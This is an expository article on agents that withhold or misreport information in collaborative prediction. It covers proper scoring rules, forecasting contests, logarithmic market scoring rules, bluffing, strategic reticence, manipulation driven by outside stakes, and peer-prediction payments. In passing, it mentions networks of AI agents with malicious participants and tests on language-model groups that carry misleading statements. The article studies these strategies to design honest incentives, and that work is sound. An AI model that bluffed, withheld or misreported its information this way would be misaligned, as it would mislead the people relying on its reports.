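# Agents that withhold or misreport information in collaborative prediction

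## What collaborative prediction is, and what withholding and misreporting do to it

Collaborative prediction combines the knowledge of several agents, which can be people or computer programs, into a single forecast. A collaborative prediction system is any arrangement for doing this, such as a panel whose estimates someone averages, an office betting pool, or a committee that argues until it agrees on a number. Such systems exist because knowledge about most questions is spread across many people. They are vulnerable because they rely entirely on what the agents report. An agent can withhold evidence, so that the forecast is based on less than the group knows, or misreport by stating something it does not believe, so that the forecast is based on a falsehood.

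*Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2005) sorts the methods into averaging independent judgments, deliberating, and betting. A homeowner who asks three estate agents for a valuation and takes the mean is averaging, and a vote does the same for yes-or-no questions. A jury that discusses the evidence before its verdict is deliberating. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) gives an example of betting, in which a software company wants to know whether a product will ship in March or in June. Staff take turns changing a public probability, and the company pays each of them according to how much the change improved the forecast (a market scoring rule). One programmer is 80% sure of March at first. He then hears about technical problems and a project manager on sick leave, sees that a colleague has put March at 40%, and settles on 70%.

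In *Argumentation-based Information Exchange in Prediction Markets*, Ontañón and Plaza compared three ways of combining agents' predictions. Eight software agents, each with about 28 examples to learn from, had to classify marine sponges. A majority vote was right 88.93% of the time. Accuracy was 89.71% when agents bet in proportion to their confidence, and 91.29% when each agent discussed the case with two others before betting. With four discussion partners, individual agents improved further, but group accuracy fell to 91.07% because their errors became more similar. These differences are small. All the agents were honest, and Ontañón and Plaza left untrustworthy agents to future work.

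### Signals, log-odds and scores

A signal is the private piece of evidence that one agent holds about the question. The prior is the probability of the event before accounting for any signals, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Updating from prior to posterior is easiest in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes 0.847 and 0.3 becomes −0.847. The statistician Good gives the rule in *Weight of Evidence* that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives an example in base-2 logarithms: from even odds, evidence worth −1, +2 and +1 adds up to +2, which means odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

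A signal that is right 70% of the time, whether or not the event happens, has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, or about 3.7 decibans. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. The weights of several signals can be added only if the signals are independent given the outcome. Two agents who read the same newspaper have only one signal, and a group that counts it twice will be overconfident.

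The pooling rule is the formula that combines the reports. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that, for independent experts who answer yes or no, the rule most likely to be right weights each vote by the log-odds of that expert being correct. This assumes that the group knows how reliable each expert is. If it does not, it has to estimate reliability from data, and a dishonest agent can exploit the estimate.

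The standard measure of a forecast's quality, the Brier score, comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", meaning predicting something other than what they thought would happen. The usual modern form of the score is (p−y)², the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Lower scores are better. Brier's own version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain scores 0.42 if it rains three times in ten.

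Why the score favours the truth takes two lines of algebra. If an agent believes that the probability is b and reports r, its expected score is

b(1−r)² + (1−b)r² = b(1−b) + (r−b)².

The agent cannot change b(1−b), and (r−b)² is zero only when r = b.

A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if reporting its true belief maximises a forecaster's expected payment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well in expectation. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance |p−y| between the reported probability p and the outcome y (0 or 1), an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 minimises its expected penalty by reporting 1.

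The algebra covers one forecast by one agent that cares only about its score. It also shows how little an agent can lose by lying. Suppose a firm pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). An agent that believes the probability is 0.9 but reports 0.7 loses (0.2)² × $100, or $4, on average. If reporting 0.7 is worth more than $4 to the agent for some other reason, the scoring rule won't be enough to keep it honest.

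### Withholding, misreporting, error and omission

Withholding means not revealing a signal one holds. Misreporting means stating a signal, belief or argument that differs from the one held. An agent is dishonest if it does either on purpose. Ghoneim and Williamson make nearly the same distinction for betting markets. In their account, a truthful agent reports its final belief without delay, while a manipulator delays its report (a temporary form of withholding), reports a false belief, or misleads the others, for instance by spreading rumours outside the market.

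When agents exchange arguments as well as forecasts, they can misreport both. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes a system that blocks any forecast that conflicts with the agent's own stated view of the arguments. An agent can still submit a false forecast if it misstates its view of the arguments to match.

An honest mistake can look identical to a deliberate misreport. An honest agent whose signal is right 70% of the time will be wrong in three reports out of ten, and no single wrong report distinguishes it from a liar. Many honest agents can also be wrong at once. When Ontañón and Plaza gave their software agents extremely lopsided samples to learn from, the agents became confident about cases they got wrong, although none of them lied. Accuracy fell to 55.57% for majority voting and 49.71% for betting without discussion. Having each agent argue with three partners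 brought the market's accuracy back up to 67.43%. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of networks of AI agents, lists correlated error, malicious participation and strategic influence as separate causes of a distorted group judgment. To tell these causes apart, an observer needs either a long record for each agent or access to the signals themselves. Experimenters who assign the signals have that access, but operators of working markets usually don't.

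Unintended omission occurs when an agent leaves out its signal without meaning to hide it, because nobody asked or because it did not see that the fact mattered. Sunstein takes his examples from two official inquiries. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the CIA had failed to draw out information about Iraqi weapons that its own employees held, and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that dissenting opinions had trouble rising through NASA's hierarchy. He suggests that people stay silent either because they defer to what others have already said and conclude that their own contrary evidence must be mistaken, or because they fear the disapproval of colleagues and superiors. Silence out of deference is unintended omission, but silence out of fear is deliberate, so the definition above counts it as dishonesty, although that word is harsh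 for a worried engineer. The forecast loses the same signal in both cases. Psychologists have studied this effect with hidden profiles, which are group tasks in which members can identify the right option only by pooling their private facts.

### Why agents do it

The most obvious motive for withholding or misreporting information is a stake in the outcome, or in the decision that depends on the forecast. A manager whose budget depends on a project looking healthy has reason to keep quiet about a delay. Agents without such a stake still have reason to withhold information if they compete for the best individual score, because sharing a signal improves their competitors' forecasts too. Agents who worry about their reputation are drawn towards what the boss or the majority already thinks, as in Sunstein's cases.

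Later profit is a subtler motive. In a betting market, an agent may bluff by trading against its own information so that others follow, then profit from their errors. This opportunity exists wherever an agent's payment depends on what someone else does next. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) deals with questions whose answers nobody can check, so a later agent's report determines an earlier agent's reward. If the later agent reads and believes the earlier report, the earlier agent can try to influence the report that sets its reward.

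An agent may withhold information because it is confidential, without wishing to deceive anyone. A lawyer or an employee under a secrecy agreement may even say that she knows something she cannot share. Finally, an outsider may have compromised the agent by bribing it, hacking it, or feeding it false material, which the agent can then report sincerely. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) includes tests on groups of language models in which the misleading statements are held by three agents or spread across all of them, so there is no single bad agent to remove.

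Ghoneim and Williamson add malice and plain irrationality, which matter for design because a payment rule influences only agents that want the payment. Much theory sets aside the question of motive. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) studies voting by digital token holders and assumes they all want the correct answer, but concedes that ignoring malicious behaviour is unrealistic.

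### Five agents and one question

Suppose five agents are forecasting an event with a prior of 1/2, and each has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. Each "yes" adds 0.847 to the group's log-odds, and each "no" subtracts 0.847. Four agents have a "yes" signal and one has a "no". If all five report honestly, the group's log-odds are 3 × 0.847 ≈ 2.542 and its forecast is 0.927. Now suppose one of the "yes" agents is dishonest.

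| What the fourth "yes" agent does | Log-odds | Group forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "yes" | 2.542 | 0.927 | 0.005 | 0.859 |
| Stays silent, and the group ignores the gap | 1.695 | 0.845 | 0.024 | 0.714 |
| Reports "no", and the group believes it | 0.847 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |

A lie moves the log-odds twice as far as silence does, because it removes true evidence and adds equally strong false evidence for the other side. When the event happens, silence makes the group's score about four and a half times worse, and the lie makes it seventeen times worse. When the event doesn't happen, the deceived group scores better than the honest one would have, because it was less confident of the wrong answer. A single outcome therefore proves little about whether anyone lied. Averaged over both outcomes at the honest group's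 odds, the expected score is 0.068 with honesty, 0.074 with silence and 0.119 with the lie, where lower is better. Silence worsens the expected score by 0.007 and the lie by 0.052, nearly eight times as much.

The same lie does more harm when the group is less certain. If the other four agents are split two against two, the group's probability of "yes" is 0.70 if the fifth agent honestly reports "yes", 0.50 if it stays silent, and 0.30 if it lies. Under a simple majority vote, a lie by one member of the majority reverses the outcome if the honest vote would have been three to two, but not if it would have been four to one.

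### What the group knows about the liar

All these figures assume that the group does not suspect the agent of misreporting. Suppose instead that the group knows the agent reports its signal faithfully a fraction q of the time. If the signal is right with probability p, the report is right with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). *Towards Group Learning* (2022) has the same expression for a related problem, in which a fallible judge rates a fallible expert.

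With p = 0.7, an agent that lies every time (q = 0) sends reports that are right 30% of the time. Their weight is −0.847, so the group reads "no" as "yes" and is back at 0.927. A consistent liar whom everyone recognises is therefore exactly as informative as an honest agent. If an agent flips its report a quarter of the time (q = 0.75), its reports are right 60% of the time and have a weight of 0.405. At q = 0.5, the report is unrelated to the signal and has zero weight. In simulations of people labelling data, *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) found the same symmetry around a flip rate of one half in the score that identified bad labellers. This fits the idea that the worst independent adversary answers at random.

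That ranking holds only for a group that knows q. The consistent liar does the most harm to a group that takes every report at face value, as a simple majority vote does. Strnad notes that, under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters drives the majority towards certain error. An intelligent liar also won't stay predictable, because once the group has learned to reverse the liar's reports, the liar can mislead it by telling the truth.

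A group that thinks there is a one in four chance that an agent always lies should give a single report from it a weight of 0.405, the same as if the agent flipped a quarter of its reports. Over many questions with known answers, the group can learn whether the agent always lies.

The same reasoning applies to silence. If the group knows that an agent always reports a "no" and always hides a "yes", silence reveals a "yes" and the forecast returns to 0.927. If the same agent has no signal half the time, silence is ambiguous and adds 0.268 to the log-odds, for a forecast of 0.877. If the agent would have kept quiet whatever its signal, as with a duty of confidentiality, silence carries no information and the correct forecast is 0.845.

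Everything so far concerns one dishonest agent acting alone. If two of the four "yes" agents agree to report "no", an unsuspecting group's probability of "yes" falls from 0.927 to 0.30, so the group now favours "no". Such a pair is also harder to find than a lone agent, because a group without an answer key has to judge its members by how well they agree with one another, and the colluders agree with each other perfectly. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes unintentional mistakes, random answers and deliberately wrong answers, and treats colluding adversaries as a particularly hard case.

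## Theory of scored forecasts: when honest reporting pays in contests and markets

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who reports once, is paid in proportion to the score, and has no other stake. Real arrangements often don't meet these conditions. Contests pay for rank instead of score, prediction markets let traders report more than once, and some participants gain or lose depending on the forecast.

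### Prizes for the best forecaster

Suppose Alice and Bob compete for one prize by forecasting a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Each has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. The prize goes to the lower Brier score, and a coin toss settles ties. Bob honestly reports his probability of "yes", which is either 0.7 or 0.3. Alice's signal is "yes", so she believes the probability is 0.7.

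If she reports 0.7, her chance of the prize is 50%. She ties with Bob if he also reports 0.7, and if he reports 0.3, each is equally likely to win. If she reports 0.71, she beats Bob's 0.7 whenever the event happens, and her chance of winning rises to 70%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Bob can do the same and report 0.72. The escalation stops only when both report certainty. Each then has a 50% chance again, and neither gains by backing down.

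Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident, and so does a decision maker who takes their reports at face value. In the paper's example, two forecasters may both report 1 when the right probability is 0.845. A decision maker who understands the contest can correct for this by treating a report of 1 as a "yes" signal, which on its own implies a probability of 0.7. But this requires knowing how competitive each forecaster is, which is seldom obvious to an outsider.

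Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, kept the single prize and changed how the organiser awards it. Their method scores each of n forecasters between 0 and 1, with higher being better, and then draws the winner by lottery. Forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, and under a proper scoring rule she maximises that chance by reporting what she believes. If forecasts are scored by one minus the Brier score, Alice has a 50% chance of winning when she and Bob both report honestly. If she reports certainty instead, her chance falls to 45.5%.

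The drawback is a weak link between skill and reward. On one question, a forecaster who is certain of the correct answer has only a 62.5% chance of beating one who reports 0.5. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster gets the prize approaches 1, but this can be slow. If one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.20 and her only rival averages 0.22, she wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. Honest reporting in this version also depends on forecasters believing that the questions are unrelated, so that news about one does not change their beliefs about another. Questions about a single election or epidemic would not meet this condition.

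### How the logarithmic market scoring rule works

Contests collect separate forecasts, while a market builds one forecast through successive corrections, which somebody has to pay for. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, recall the "no-trade" theorems, which say that rational, risk-neutral traders with the same prior will not bet against each other in a zero-sum market. An offer to bet reveals that the other trader knows something, which is a reason to decline. Hanson's market scoring rule solves this problem with a sponsor who expects to lose money.

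In the logarithmic version, the sponsor posts an opening probability and chooses a scale b, which sets the size of the stakes. A trader may change the current probability r to a new value r′ at any time. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives b times the logarithm of the probability that r′ gave to the actual outcome, minus b times the logarithm of the probability that r gave to it. If the difference is negative, the trader pays.

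In an example with base-2 logarithms, b = $100 and an opening probability of 0.5, Alice and Bob each have a "yes" signal that is correct 70% of the time. Alice moves the probability to 0.7. Bob combines his signal with what he learned from Alice's move and raises the probability to 0.845. If the event happens, Alice receives $48.54 and Bob $27.13. If it doesn't, Alice pays $73.70 and Bob $95.11. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score and receives their own, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sponsor's net payment depends on the opening and closing probabilities, not the ones in between. With n possible outcomes and equal opening odds, the sponsor can never lose more than b log n, which is $100 here.

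A trader who trades once does best by being honest. If she believes p, her expected gain from moving r to r′ is

b × [D(p‖r) − D(p‖r′)],

where D(p‖r) = p log(p/r) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−r)). This quantity, the relative entropy, measures how far r is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The old price r was there before she arrived, so all she controls is D(p‖r′), and she brings it to zero by setting r′ = p. Alice's honest move to 0.7 earns her $11.87 on average. Had she exaggerated to 0.9, she would have lost $10.30 on average.

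### Waiting and bluffing

The argument no longer holds when Alice can trade again, because her first trade influences Bob's, which sets the price she faces when she returns. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues distinguish two ways of exploiting this. One is bluffing, which means betting against one's own information to mislead later traders. The other, which they call "strategic reticence", is withholding information by delaying a trade, abstaining, or moving the price only part of the way to one's belief.

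Whether a trader profits from either tactic depends on how the traders' signals relate to one another. *Gaming Prediction Markets* compares two cases. In the first, the outcome already exists and each signal is a separate noisy reading of it, so the signals are independent given the outcome. The paper's example is a batch of products made from good or bad materials. One in a hundred breaks in the first month if the materials are good and one in ten if they are bad, and each buyer sees only whether their own product broke. In the second case, the signals are unrelated causes that together produce the outcome, as votes produce an election result, so they are unconditionally independent. Informative signals cannot be independent in both senses, and many real signals are not independent in either sense.

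The model makes strong assumptions. The market covers one yes-or-no event, and traders act in a fixed order. They are risk-neutral, apply Bayes' rule perfectly, and each receive one private signal before the market opens. They all know the joint probability distribution of the outcome and all the signals, so they know exactly how reliable every other trader's signal is. Their only payments come from the market, and they never run out of money.

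The central case has three turns: Alice, Bob, Alice. Each trader is honest on his or her last turn, for the reason given above, so the final price reflects both signals. Their total profit is therefore fixed, and Alice does best by leaving Bob as little of it as possible. When the signals are independent given the outcome, Alice's signal helps to predict Bob's. The more she reveals, the less new information Bob can add, so she minimises his profit by revealing everything on her first turn. When the signals are unconditionally independent, Alice's signal doesn't help to predict Bob's, and knowing it makes his more valuable, so she does best to reveal nothing on that turn.

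Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any finite number of traders and turns by treating everyone who trades between two of Alice's turns as one composite Bob. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no trader gains by deviating alone. Immediate honest trading is the only equilibrium if the traders' signals are informative, independent given the outcome, and lead to different beliefs when they differ. If the signals are instead unconditionally independent, honest trading is not an equilibrium when anyone trades more than once. In a market with no fixed last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades, because the trader about to reveal the second-to-last piece would rather hold some back and trade again later.

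Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, proved that when b = 1, a trader's expected payment for revealing a signal equals the amount, in bits, by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the event, given the information already in the market. An event with a 50% chance has 1 bit of uncertainty, one with a 25% chance has 0.811 bits, and a settled event has none.

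Suppose an event happens only if two fair private bits, one held by Alice and one by Bob, are both 1. The prior is 25%. Revealing one bit makes the event either impossible or 50% likely, with equal probability, so average uncertainty falls from 0.811 bits to 0.5. Whoever reveals first earns 0.311 on average, and whoever reveals second earns 0.5. With an even prior and two signals that are each right 70% of the time, the first signal lowers uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.881, and the second lowers it to 0.781 on average, so the first trader earns 0.119 and the second earns 0.100.

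| Private information | Earned by revealing first (bits) | Earned by revealing second (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 70% signals, independent given the outcome | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| Event happens if two fair bits are both 1 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.811 |
| Event happens if two fair bits differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is Kong and Schoenebeck's example of false consensus. Alice and Bob both announce 50% and so agree immediately, although pooling their bits would have told them the outcome with certainty. A steady price therefore does not prove that traders have revealed all they know. Kong and Schoenebeck show that it is much better evidence when signals are independent given the outcome. In that case, if each trader's remaining information is worth at most ε bits, the remaining information of all n traders together is worth at most nε bits.

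Bluffing follows the same pattern. In the market with two 70% signals, suppose Alice has a "yes" but moves the price to 0.3, and Bob believes her completely. Her false trade scores 0.489 bits less on average than an honest one would. She recovers 0.414 bits when she returns to correct the price after Bob's trade, so she ends up 0.075 bits worse off than if she had been honest.

When the event requires both bits to be 1, Alice can exploit a Bob who trusts her trades. If she holds a 0 and trades as though she held a 1, a trusting Bob with a 1 sets the probability to 100%, and the logarithmic rule then gives her an unlimited score for correcting him. A rational Bob won't be that trusting. Chen and colleagues solved a version of this game in which Alice must either trade honestly on her first turn or act as though she held a 1. In their solution for fair bits, Alice bluffs one time in three when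 she holds a 0. Bob therefore sets the probability to 75% instead of 100% when he holds a 1 and Alice appears to as well. Alice earns 0.415 bits on average, more than the 0.311 from revealing honestly but less than the 0.5 from keeping quiet until Bob has traded. Because the restricted game does not let her keep quiet, the result shows that bluffing can be an equilibrium, but not that it is her best option.

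Dynamic parimutuel markets can give traders another reason to withhold information. In these markets, traders who bet on the right outcome divide the whole pool of money, and the price of a share changes as people buy. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence* shows that a trader who expects sufficiently better-informed traders to arrive later may reveal only part of what she knows, or stay out of the market altogether.

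### Substitutes and complements

Most real information fits neither kind of independence. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, found a more general dividing line using a distinction from the economics of ordinary goods. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and complements if each is worth more. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gains little from a barometer after seeing a cloudy sky, so the two signals are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements because neither is much use alone for predicting rain, but rain is likely when they are close together.

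A trader can reveal a noisy version of what she knows, so the definitions of substitutes and complements must cover partial disclosure. Signals are strong substitutes if learning more about one, even through a randomised hint, never raises the value of another, and strong complements if it never lowers that value. Chen and Waggoner proved that when signals are strict strong substitutes, every equilibrium is a rush, in which each trader reveals everything she knows before the next newcomer's first turn. When signals are strict strong complements, traders delay revealing information as long as they can in every equilibrium that rules out empty threats. Both results require that traders can infer one another's signals from honest trades. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading for which no equilibrium that rules out empty threats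 is a rush.

A trader's signal can also combine different kinds of information. An engineer may know one fact that everybody will soon discover and another that matters only in combination with a supplier's private schedule. She then has reason to reveal the first immediately and withhold the second. Neither theorem covers such a mixed signal as a whole.

A signal's value depends partly on the scoring rule, and Chen and Waggoner warn that the reassuring result for signals independent given the outcome is specific to the logarithmic rule. Their counterexample uses the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score. An event has a prior of 90%, and two traders have such signals, each right 80% of the time. These figures imply that the trader who reveals first reduces the expected Brier score by 0.015 and the one who reveals second reduces it by 0.019, so both would rather wait. One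 contrary signal lowers the probability only to 69%, whereas two lower it to 36%, and the quadratic rule rewards that larger movement relatively well. Under the logarithmic rule, the same signal earns 0.105 bits if revealed first and 0.085 if revealed second, so both traders would rather go first. The quadratic rule does not always favor waiting. With an even prior and signals that are right 70% of the time, going first reduces the expected Brier score by 0.040 and going second reduces it by 0.029.

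Chen and Waggoner show that a sponsor cannot always turn traders' signals into substitutes by choosing the scoring rule, even after studying their information. For example, if an event happens when two independent bits differ, and each bit is 1 with a probability between 25% and 75%, the bits are complements under every scoring rule. Unconditionally independent signals are complements under both the logarithmic and the quadratic rule, so switching between those two rules would not make them substitutes. Fitting the rule to the signals is also hard in practice, since a sponsor usually runs a market because she does not know what the traders know or how their information fits together.

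### Discounting later trades

To discourage waiting, a sponsor can make late trades worth less. Chen and colleagues propose multiplying each trader's gain or loss by a factor that shrinks as the market goes on. In the version they analyse, two traders alternate, and the factor is 1 for the first pair of trades and is multiplied by a fixed number δ between 0 and 1 for each later pair. When signals are independent given the outcome, discounting does not harm incentives, because traders already want to go first.

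For unconditionally independent signals, they prove that the price converges on the value it would have if both traders revealed everything. Let D₀ be the expected gap in relative entropy between the opening price and that value, and Dₙ the gap after n trades. In every equilibrium,

Dₙ ≤ D₀ × δ^(κn), with κ = −log(1+C) / (4 log C).

C measures how complementary the signals are. It is the lowest value that a certain ratio reaches during the game: the sum of what each trader would earn by going first, divided by what the two can earn together. In the game where both bits must be 1, the ratio starts at 0.622/0.811, or about 0.77. If it never fell below that, κ would be 0.54, and with δ = 0.9 the bound on the remaining gap would halve about every twelve trades.

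The guarantee applies only in the long run, so traders may still bluff along the way, and honest trading on the first turn need not be an equilibrium. Immediate disclosure is better than waiting only under heavy discounting. In the same game, Alice earns 0.311 bits by disclosing now or 0.5δ by waiting, so she does better to disclose immediately only if δ is below 0.62. When the event depends on whether the bits differ, C is zero, and the theorem excludes that case because neither trader can earn anything by going first.

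Chen and colleagues do not discuss the drawbacks of discounting, but some follow from the formula. A trader who learns something late earns less for reporting it, even if she is honest. At δ = 0.9, profits after twelve trades are worth 53% of their original value. At δ = 0.5, the bound halves about every two trades, but a trader who receives news in the sixth round earns only about 3% of the undiscounted profit. Discounting therefore works well when people hold their information from the start, and poorly in a long-running market on a changing situation. It also shrinks losses, so someone who wants to push the price in the wrong direction loses less money by doing so near the end, when other traders have the least reason to correct it.

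### Traders with a stake outside the market

In the cases so far, traders lie or wait to earn more from the market itself. They may also have outside incentives, as when a manager's project depends on the forecast. *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2010) studies a trader, Alice, who first reports to a proper scoring rule and can then profit from Bob's mistakes in a later market. Bob knows this and partly discounts her report. In equilibrium, the sponsor of the scoring rule learns as much as if Alice had seen only a noisy version of her signal. The amount of noise depends on the information structure, and in some cases it is zero. A market run by someone else can therefore make reports less informative, even when the sponsor uses a proper scoring rule.

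In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) let a trader's outside payment depend on the market's final price. Suppose Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, in a market with b = $100 and an even prior. Each has a signal that is correct 70% of the time, and Alice also receives a bonus of $200 times the final probability. If her signal is "no", reporting 0.7 instead of 0.3 costs her $48.90 on average in the market. If Bob believes her, the false report also raises the expected final probability from 0.30 to 0.645, which adds $68.97 to her average bonus and leaves her $20.07 better off than honest reporting would.

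If everyone knows about the bonus, the final price can still reflect all the traders' information. When Alice has a "yes" signal, she moves the price past her true belief, to 0.77. Making the same move with a "no" signal would cost her $71.60, more than she could gain from the bonus. Bob can therefore treat 0.77 as proof of a "yes" signal, and he sets the final price correctly. Convincing him this way costs Alice about $1.90 in expected market losses. Chen, Gao and colleagues show that such fully informative equilibria exist in many cases when the outside stake is certain and common knowledge. There are also equilibria in which Alice makes the same move whatever her signal, so her information is lost.

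Uncertainty about the stake does more damage than the stake itself. Suppose Bob does not know whether Alice has a bonus. If she has no bonus and a "yes" signal, she reports 0.7, since she gains nothing by giving up some of her payoff to be believed. If she has a bonus and a "no" signal, she can make the same report. Bob therefore has to discount every report of 0.7, and if the possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium conveys all of Alice's information. This is a good argument for making traders disclose their interests, although a disclosure rule helps only as far as the sponsor can enforce it.

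A larger subsidy also makes lying cost more. If the sponsor doubles b, the false report costs Alice $97.80, and the $200 bonus no longer justifies it. Doubling b also doubles the sponsor's maximum loss.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator may improve a market's forecast. When a trader pushes the price away from the truth, anyone who knows enough to push it back can profit, which gives people a reason to become informed. Their model adapts one by the economist Albert Kyle, in which a market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the asset's expected value. They add a manipulator who wants the price near some target. When the other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value has no effect on prices, because the market maker expects a push of that size and subtracts it. Greater uncertainty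 about the target can increase accuracy by making informed trading more profitable.

In a simple version of Kyle's model that treats a manipulator's unpredictable orders as random noise, manipulation can make the price more accurate by attracting informed traders. If N traders know the value, 1/(N+1) of the initial variance remains after the price is observed. More noise doesn't change this fraction, because informed traders bet more when there is more noise to hide in, but it does raise their profits. Suppose the initial variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and research costs each trader 0.22. Two informed traders earn 0.236 each before that cost, while a third trader would reduce everyone's profit to 0.144, so two enter and 1/3 of the variance remains. If a manipulator doubles the standard deviation of the noise, three informed traders can earn 0.289 each, so three enter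 and the remaining variance falls to 1/4.

The result holds only if the other traders expect the manipulator. If the noise doubles and nobody notices, the market maker keeps interpreting orders as before, no new researcher arrives, and the expected squared error of the price rises from 1/3 to 1, which makes the price no better than the initial guess. Accuracy also falls, though by less, if traders know about the manipulator but misjudge the average target, because they subtract the wrong amount.

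New informed traders must also be able to enter the market. If only two employees know the decisive facts and nobody else can learn them at any price, extra profit won't bring new information into the market. Informed traders also need enough money to bet against the manipulator, and enough time to do so before anyone acts on the price. If a manipulator makes the last trade before a board meeting, nobody can correct the price before the board sees it. Traders must also trust that an observable outcome will eventually settle their bets, because their reward for correcting a false price comes from being right about that outcome. Evidence from laboratory markets and field records is needed to judge whether real traders anticipate and correct such manipulation.

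## Theory of peer comparison: rewarding honesty when no outcome can be checked

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the forecast with, and many questions never have one. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* gives several examples. Nobody sees what would have happened without a policy, so its effect is hard to verify, and people can disagree indefinitely about whether a social media post counts as misinformation. Late outcomes cause a milder form of the problem. At 5% interest, a $4 penalty that an agent will pay for a false forecast in thirty years, when the question resolves, is worth only 93 cents today.

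When no outcome can be checked, peer prediction pays agents by comparing their reports with one another. This can work because agents who observe the same thing have related signals. An agent with a "yes" signal should expect more "yes" signals among the others than it otherwise would, so its signal is evidence about their reports as well as about the event.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose Alice and Bob each get a signal about a yes/no question. Each signal is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the prior is 1/2. A sponsor pays each of them $1 if their reports match. If Alice's signal is "yes", Bob's is also "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. So if Bob is honest, Alice earns 58 cents on average by reporting "yes" and 42 cents by reporting "no". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but both would earn more, the full dollar, by always saying "yes".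 That is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone, but it is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the signals.

With a lopsided prior, paying for agreement doesn't even make honesty an equilibrium. If the prior is 0.9 and Alice's signal is "no", there is still a 62% chance that Bob's is "yes", so she does better to report "yes". Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) fixed this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that introduced peer prediction. The sponsor turns Alice's report into a forecast of Bob's report and pays her by a proper scoring rule. This requires the sponsor to know the prior and the reliability of the signals, and it doesn't remove the uninformative equilibria.

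### Subtracting agreement on unrelated questions

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) gave each agent several questions. In a simple version of their rule, the payment is the rate at which Alice and Bob agree on the same question, minus the rate at which Alice's answer to one question matches Bob's answer to another.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Payment |
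|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Alice reverses her signals, Bob is honest | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Both reverse their signals | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Honest reporting now earns more than agreeing regardless of the signals, but two agents who both reverse their signals still earn as much as two honest ones. The incentive to be honest is also small, since an agent who lies alone gives up only 0.16 of the stake. If a false report would earn her $5 elsewhere, the sponsor needs a stake of more than $31.25 per question to make honesty more profitable.

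The rule assumes that the questions are statistically alike and unrelated to one another, and that each agent uses the same strategy on all of them. Dasgupta and Ghosh's version covers questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended it to questions with more than two. Their mechanism, correlated agreement, rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. The sponsor has to know which pairs these are or estimate them from the reports.

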